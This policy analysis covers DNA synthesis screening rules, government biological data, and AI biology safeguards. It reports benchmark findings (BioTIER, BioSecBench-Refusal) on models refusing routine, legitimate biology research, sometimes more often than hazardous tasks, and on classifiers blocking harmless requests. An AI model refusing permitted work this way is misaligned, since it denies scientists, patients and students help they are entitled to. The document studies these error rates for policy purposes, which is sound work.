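| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
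|---|---|---|
| Who has to use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| How suppliers qualify | Mainly by declaring that they comply | By using a screening service that NIST has verified, among other conditions |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on whom suppliers sell them to | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified service has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

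Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and send testers to look for weaknesses in the screening services and the suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages, with the last stage in October 2027.

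The move from self-declaration to verification is the biggest improvement. Under the old system, a supplier that skipped checks could undercut one that paid for them, and a funding agency could not easily tell the two apart. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, also considers verification real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". CAISI, which is part of NIST, is also short of money and staff.

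王 reports that Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

The policy's main weakness is that a company, private laboratory or individual that takes no federal money can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about the effect abroad, suggesting in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market, without waiting for a treaty. Her argument depends on how much of a supplier's business comes from customers who must follow the rules, so a law covering all American buyers would have a much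 stronger effect abroad than a condition on grants. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

### The bill to cover everyone

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for nucleic acid synthesis. The other signatories include Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The AI companies were asking for rules on another industry's product, which would burden them little and might relieve pressure on their own products. The manufacturers' support is more significant because they would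 have to do the screening and record-keeping. They may also benefit, since a law would bind competitors who now save money by not screening.

S.3741, a bipartisan Senate bill from early 2026, addresses mandatory screening, and the House has a counterpart, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening services against AI-designed sequences. NTI helped create IBBIS, which offers free screening software, so it has a non-commercial interest in wider screening.

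Neither bill had passed by mid-November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Without a law, a future president could weaken or withdraw the November policy without asking Congress, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

### The government's own biological data

Federal agencies are now using their large collections of scientific data to build AI models. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the Energy Department is bringing together federal datasets, supercomputers and AI tools for research. Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority areas, Nextgov reports.

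Trump's order launching the programme requires the department to vet people who want access, set strict rules on handling data, and make outside partners comply with secrecy, privacy and export laws. These are sensible precautions against thieves and foreign rivals, but they are less useful if an approved scientist receives a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for. The order does not specifically require a biosecurity test before the department shares a biological model. NSM-25 came closer to requiring one. It directed agencies to follow the US AI Safety Institute's safety guidance, where feasible, when they released models they had trained largely on biological or chemical data. That instruction ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum.

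A Senate bill, S.4069, would direct NIST to develop standards and resources for making certain biological datasets ready for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would help researchers find treatments, but it could also make sensitive data easier to misuse.

Since 2025, NIH has barred scientists who train a generative AI model on its restricted human genetic data from sharing the model with people who lack permission to see the data. The rule is meant to protect the privacy of the people who gave samples, because a model can reveal some of its training data. Officials could adopt a similar rule for restricted data on dangerous viruses, since a model trained on that data might give users the abilities that the restrictions were meant to control. The government could impose such a rule on its own programmes without new legislation, because it controls access to the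 data and owns many of the computers.

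## Who should get the most capable models for biology with fewer restrictions?

There is a good case for giving vetted scientists models with fewer biology restrictions, because the safeguards on public models also stop legitimate research. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that do this. Large institutions can meet the terms most easily, and Anthropic began with American organisations only. How much danger the vetting prevents depends largely on how capable the models that anyone can download are.

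### Two ways for a safeguard to fail

A safeguard can allow a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, so judging it takes two error rates:

harmful requests allowed ÷ all harmful requests

harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

A company could bring the first rate to zero by refusing every request, or the second by refusing none, but keeping both low is difficult. The trade-off is worse because harmful requests are rare. If a company received a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and its safeguard allowed 5% of the harmful ones and refused 2% of the rest, it would allow 5 harmful requests and refuse about 20,000 harmless ones. Only about one refusal in 200 would be justified.

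The company might still accept this, since a single successful attack could kill many people, while most refusals waste a few minutes of someone's time. But refusals are spread unevenly, and a virologist may get them all day even if someone asking about a blood test never does.

### BioTIER

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of both error rates. Fifteen specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote the test's 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each prompt over three rounds.

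| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk information | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public but answer verified researchers |
| Related but harmless biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

For more than a quarter of the prompts, the right response depends on who is asking. SecureBio counted these as prompts a model should refuse, which makes sense for a public model.

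SecureBio ran the test on 52 models that ten developers released between 2022 and 2026. Refusal rates on the 398 prompts in the first two sets ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many of the models that refused least were old or small. On the harmless set, almost every model answered almost everything, and the lowest answer rate was 75%.

The strictest models refused more harmless prompts, but mostly on subjects closely related to dangerous ones. SecureBio concludes that developers could get models to refuse fewer harmless prompts and answer fewer dangerous ones by defining the boundary between them better. A change Google made while SecureBio was finishing the work supports this. Google added refusals for programs that connect to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% with no effect on its refusals of harmless ones. Over the same three months,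 GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. The results of a safeguard test can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

A high refusal score doesn't show that a model would withstand a determined attacker, because SecureBio has not yet tested attempts to get around refusals. It also plans to extend the test to other languages and chemistry, and to measure how useful the answers are.

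### BioSecBench-Refusal

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found far more refusals of legitimate work. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it would benefit if AI models refused fewer requests. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who collaborated on the test, has described his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

The test, BioSecBench-Refusal, gives AI agents research tasks. A team of 14 specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional ones that resemble real research but hide a hazard. LatchBio tried 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds.

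Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and the gap was wider for work that needs stricter laboratory containment. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91). Combinations varied widely in how often they refused, but much less in how well they told the two kinds of task apart. The hazards were designed to be hard to spot, so these results don't show that safeguards usually refuse routine work more often than hazardous work. Safeguards would presumably refuse plainly harmful requests more often.

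Most refusals came from a company's filter, before the model had worked on the task. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. LatchBio therefore tried asking agents to judge whether a task should go ahead, without doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. With 46 tasks, that is at most three more rejections, and LatchBio calls the estimate preliminary. In one of these set-ups, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, so the extra caution seems to have done at least as much harm as good.

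SecureBio and LatchBio probably disagree about over-refusal partly because they have different standards for what a public model should answer. Some of the tasks LatchBio considers routine might belong in BioTIER's middle set, which is for verified researchers only. If so, LatchBio would count a public model's refusal of those tasks as a mistake, while SecureBio would consider it correct.

### What Anthropic changed in August 2026

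Anthropic sides with SecureBio on this point, and at first it was much stricter. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology requests. Classifiers detected these requests and passed them to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so users usually got a weaker answer instead of none. Refining the classifiers first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

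On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Patients, students and doctors gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development.

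Its reason is that these subjects are dual use. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

The 85% figure covers only one of the two error rates. If the new classifier catches everything harmful that the old one caught, then roughly 85% or more of what the old one blocked was harmless by Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for what the classifier misses. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from better accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

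### How trusted access works

Trusted access is meant to ease the trade-off by using information about the person as well as the request. The table shows the main programmes in late 2026.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose institutional mission fits the proposed research | OpenAI's main models, for approved uses | OpenAI |
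| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Universities, non-profits, government-linked bodies and small or medium-sized companies working on biological defence | Free use of GPT-Rosalind, its biology model | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists at vetted organisations | Claude Mythos, with safeguards meant for professional research | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government |

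OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. Applicants also declare their protections against misuse by insiders, such as regular access reviews and a named person who oversees access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse or a break-in, though a stolen account could go unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if someone else makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

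Even approved users face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that models may give users at selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI continues to monitor these users for abuse.

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early partners including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software for screening DNA orders, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. Selected public-health and biodefence teams in the US and allied governments can also use the model.

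Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable and to vetted users, with looser safeguards, as Mythos. The company had enrolled its first life scientists by late August. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days to support its safety work.

That arrangement is changing for business customers who want more privacy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which the data will stay on the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks will continue, but by default the customer will do any human review. This could work well against a rogue employee, but it would be much weaker if the organisation's managers were misusing the model.

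### Should companies or governments do the vetting?

AI companies can decide on applications quickly, and they know their models and see how people use them. But they earn money from many of the customers they approve, and they depend heavily on what applicants tell them. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A company that checks an applicant's employer is much less likely than an intelligence agency to know that the employer also works for the military.

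Government involvement also makes access depend on politics, though. Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for some US organisations after export controls were lifted and the government approved. A laboratory that had planned its research around the model could have lost access without doing anything wrong.

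A public body could check people and institutions once, and companies could monitor what they do with the models. Scientists would not have to apply separately to every company, and someone rejected by mistake could have a right to reasons and an appeal. Companies offer less than this. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, for example, tells applicants that it cannot give detailed feedback on proposals it turns down, though they may revise them and try again. However, if one body did all the checks, its mistakes would apply everywhere, so a spy who fooled it would get into every company's programme.

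### Who is left out

A large university probably has a compliance office that can meet OpenAI's conditions on insiders. A company with five employees may not have enough people to separate sensitive duties, and a researcher with no institution has no obvious way to qualify. OpenAI's special access programme is even harder to enter because it is limited to institutions with service agreements. These institutions request an application through their account representative.

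Rosalind Biodefense does more for small groups because it is free, accepts applications worldwide and invites smaller companies to apply. But it supports only defensive projects with a clear public benefit, so a small laboratory studying a rare cancer would need to get access another way.

Nationality has mattered more at Anthropic. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. Scientists elsewhere could apply for the 10,000 free and discounted subscriptions that Anthropic announced in August, but the company said then that those working in biology or chemistry would still be limited to Opus models.

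How much excluded scientists lose depends on the safeguards as well as on the model. In a protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, close to the 85.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.2. This is only one test, but it suggests that these scientists might lose little by using the weaker model if Anthropic relaxed the model's safeguards. It also suggests that sending risky requests to an Opus model protects the public mainly through Opus's own safeguards, and less through its more limited knowledge of biology.

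### Testing the version that vetted users get

Developers already follow part of GovAI's advice by evaluating the versions they give to trusted users. Anthropic ran its chemical and biological tests of the 5.1 generation on Mythos, the version for vetted users. One of the tests was a tabletop exercise in which PhD-level biologists worked with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. OpenAI runs its most demanding biology tests on a model that doesn't refuse.

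Those capability tests don't show whether the remaining safeguards work, though a developer could reasonably argue that they already cover the worst case, since a vetted user can't get more from a model than it can do without safeguards. A model allowed to discuss dual-use virology in detail has to make finer distinctions between requests than one that avoids virology altogether. BioTIER's three sets of prompts could test this. A trusted version should still refuse the 249 highest-risk prompts and answer the other 293, and the results would show whether relaxing the rules for the middle set had also weakened the block on the most dangerous one.

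### What vetting achieves when models are free to download

Even the best open-weight model in the BioTIER study refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, and argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available. Better refusals in open models would not solve this, because users can remove the refusals.

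The four-month estimate seems to describe capability in general, so the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. If the estimate is about right, vetting delays public access to each new level of ability by a few months. This delay is useful mainly if governments and companies use it to find out what the new models can do and to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening. It may last longer for some attackers, because the largest open models need expensive computers, and companies that rent them out could monitor their customers.

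People can draw opposite conclusions from the gap in safeguards between closed and open models. Some may conclude that companies should relax their biology safeguards, since these inconvenience scientists while attackers can use open models instead. Others may conclude that developers should stop releasing open weights once a model becomes dangerous enough, because a single release undoes everyone else's precautions. The choice depends mainly on whether open models can already give an attacker serious help. If they can't yet, restrictions on the best closed models still protect people, and there is still time to decide whether to release the next model's weights.

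Refusing too many requests can also weaken security. If a company's model keeps refusing a biologist's requests, the biologist may switch to an open model, whose use nobody monitors.
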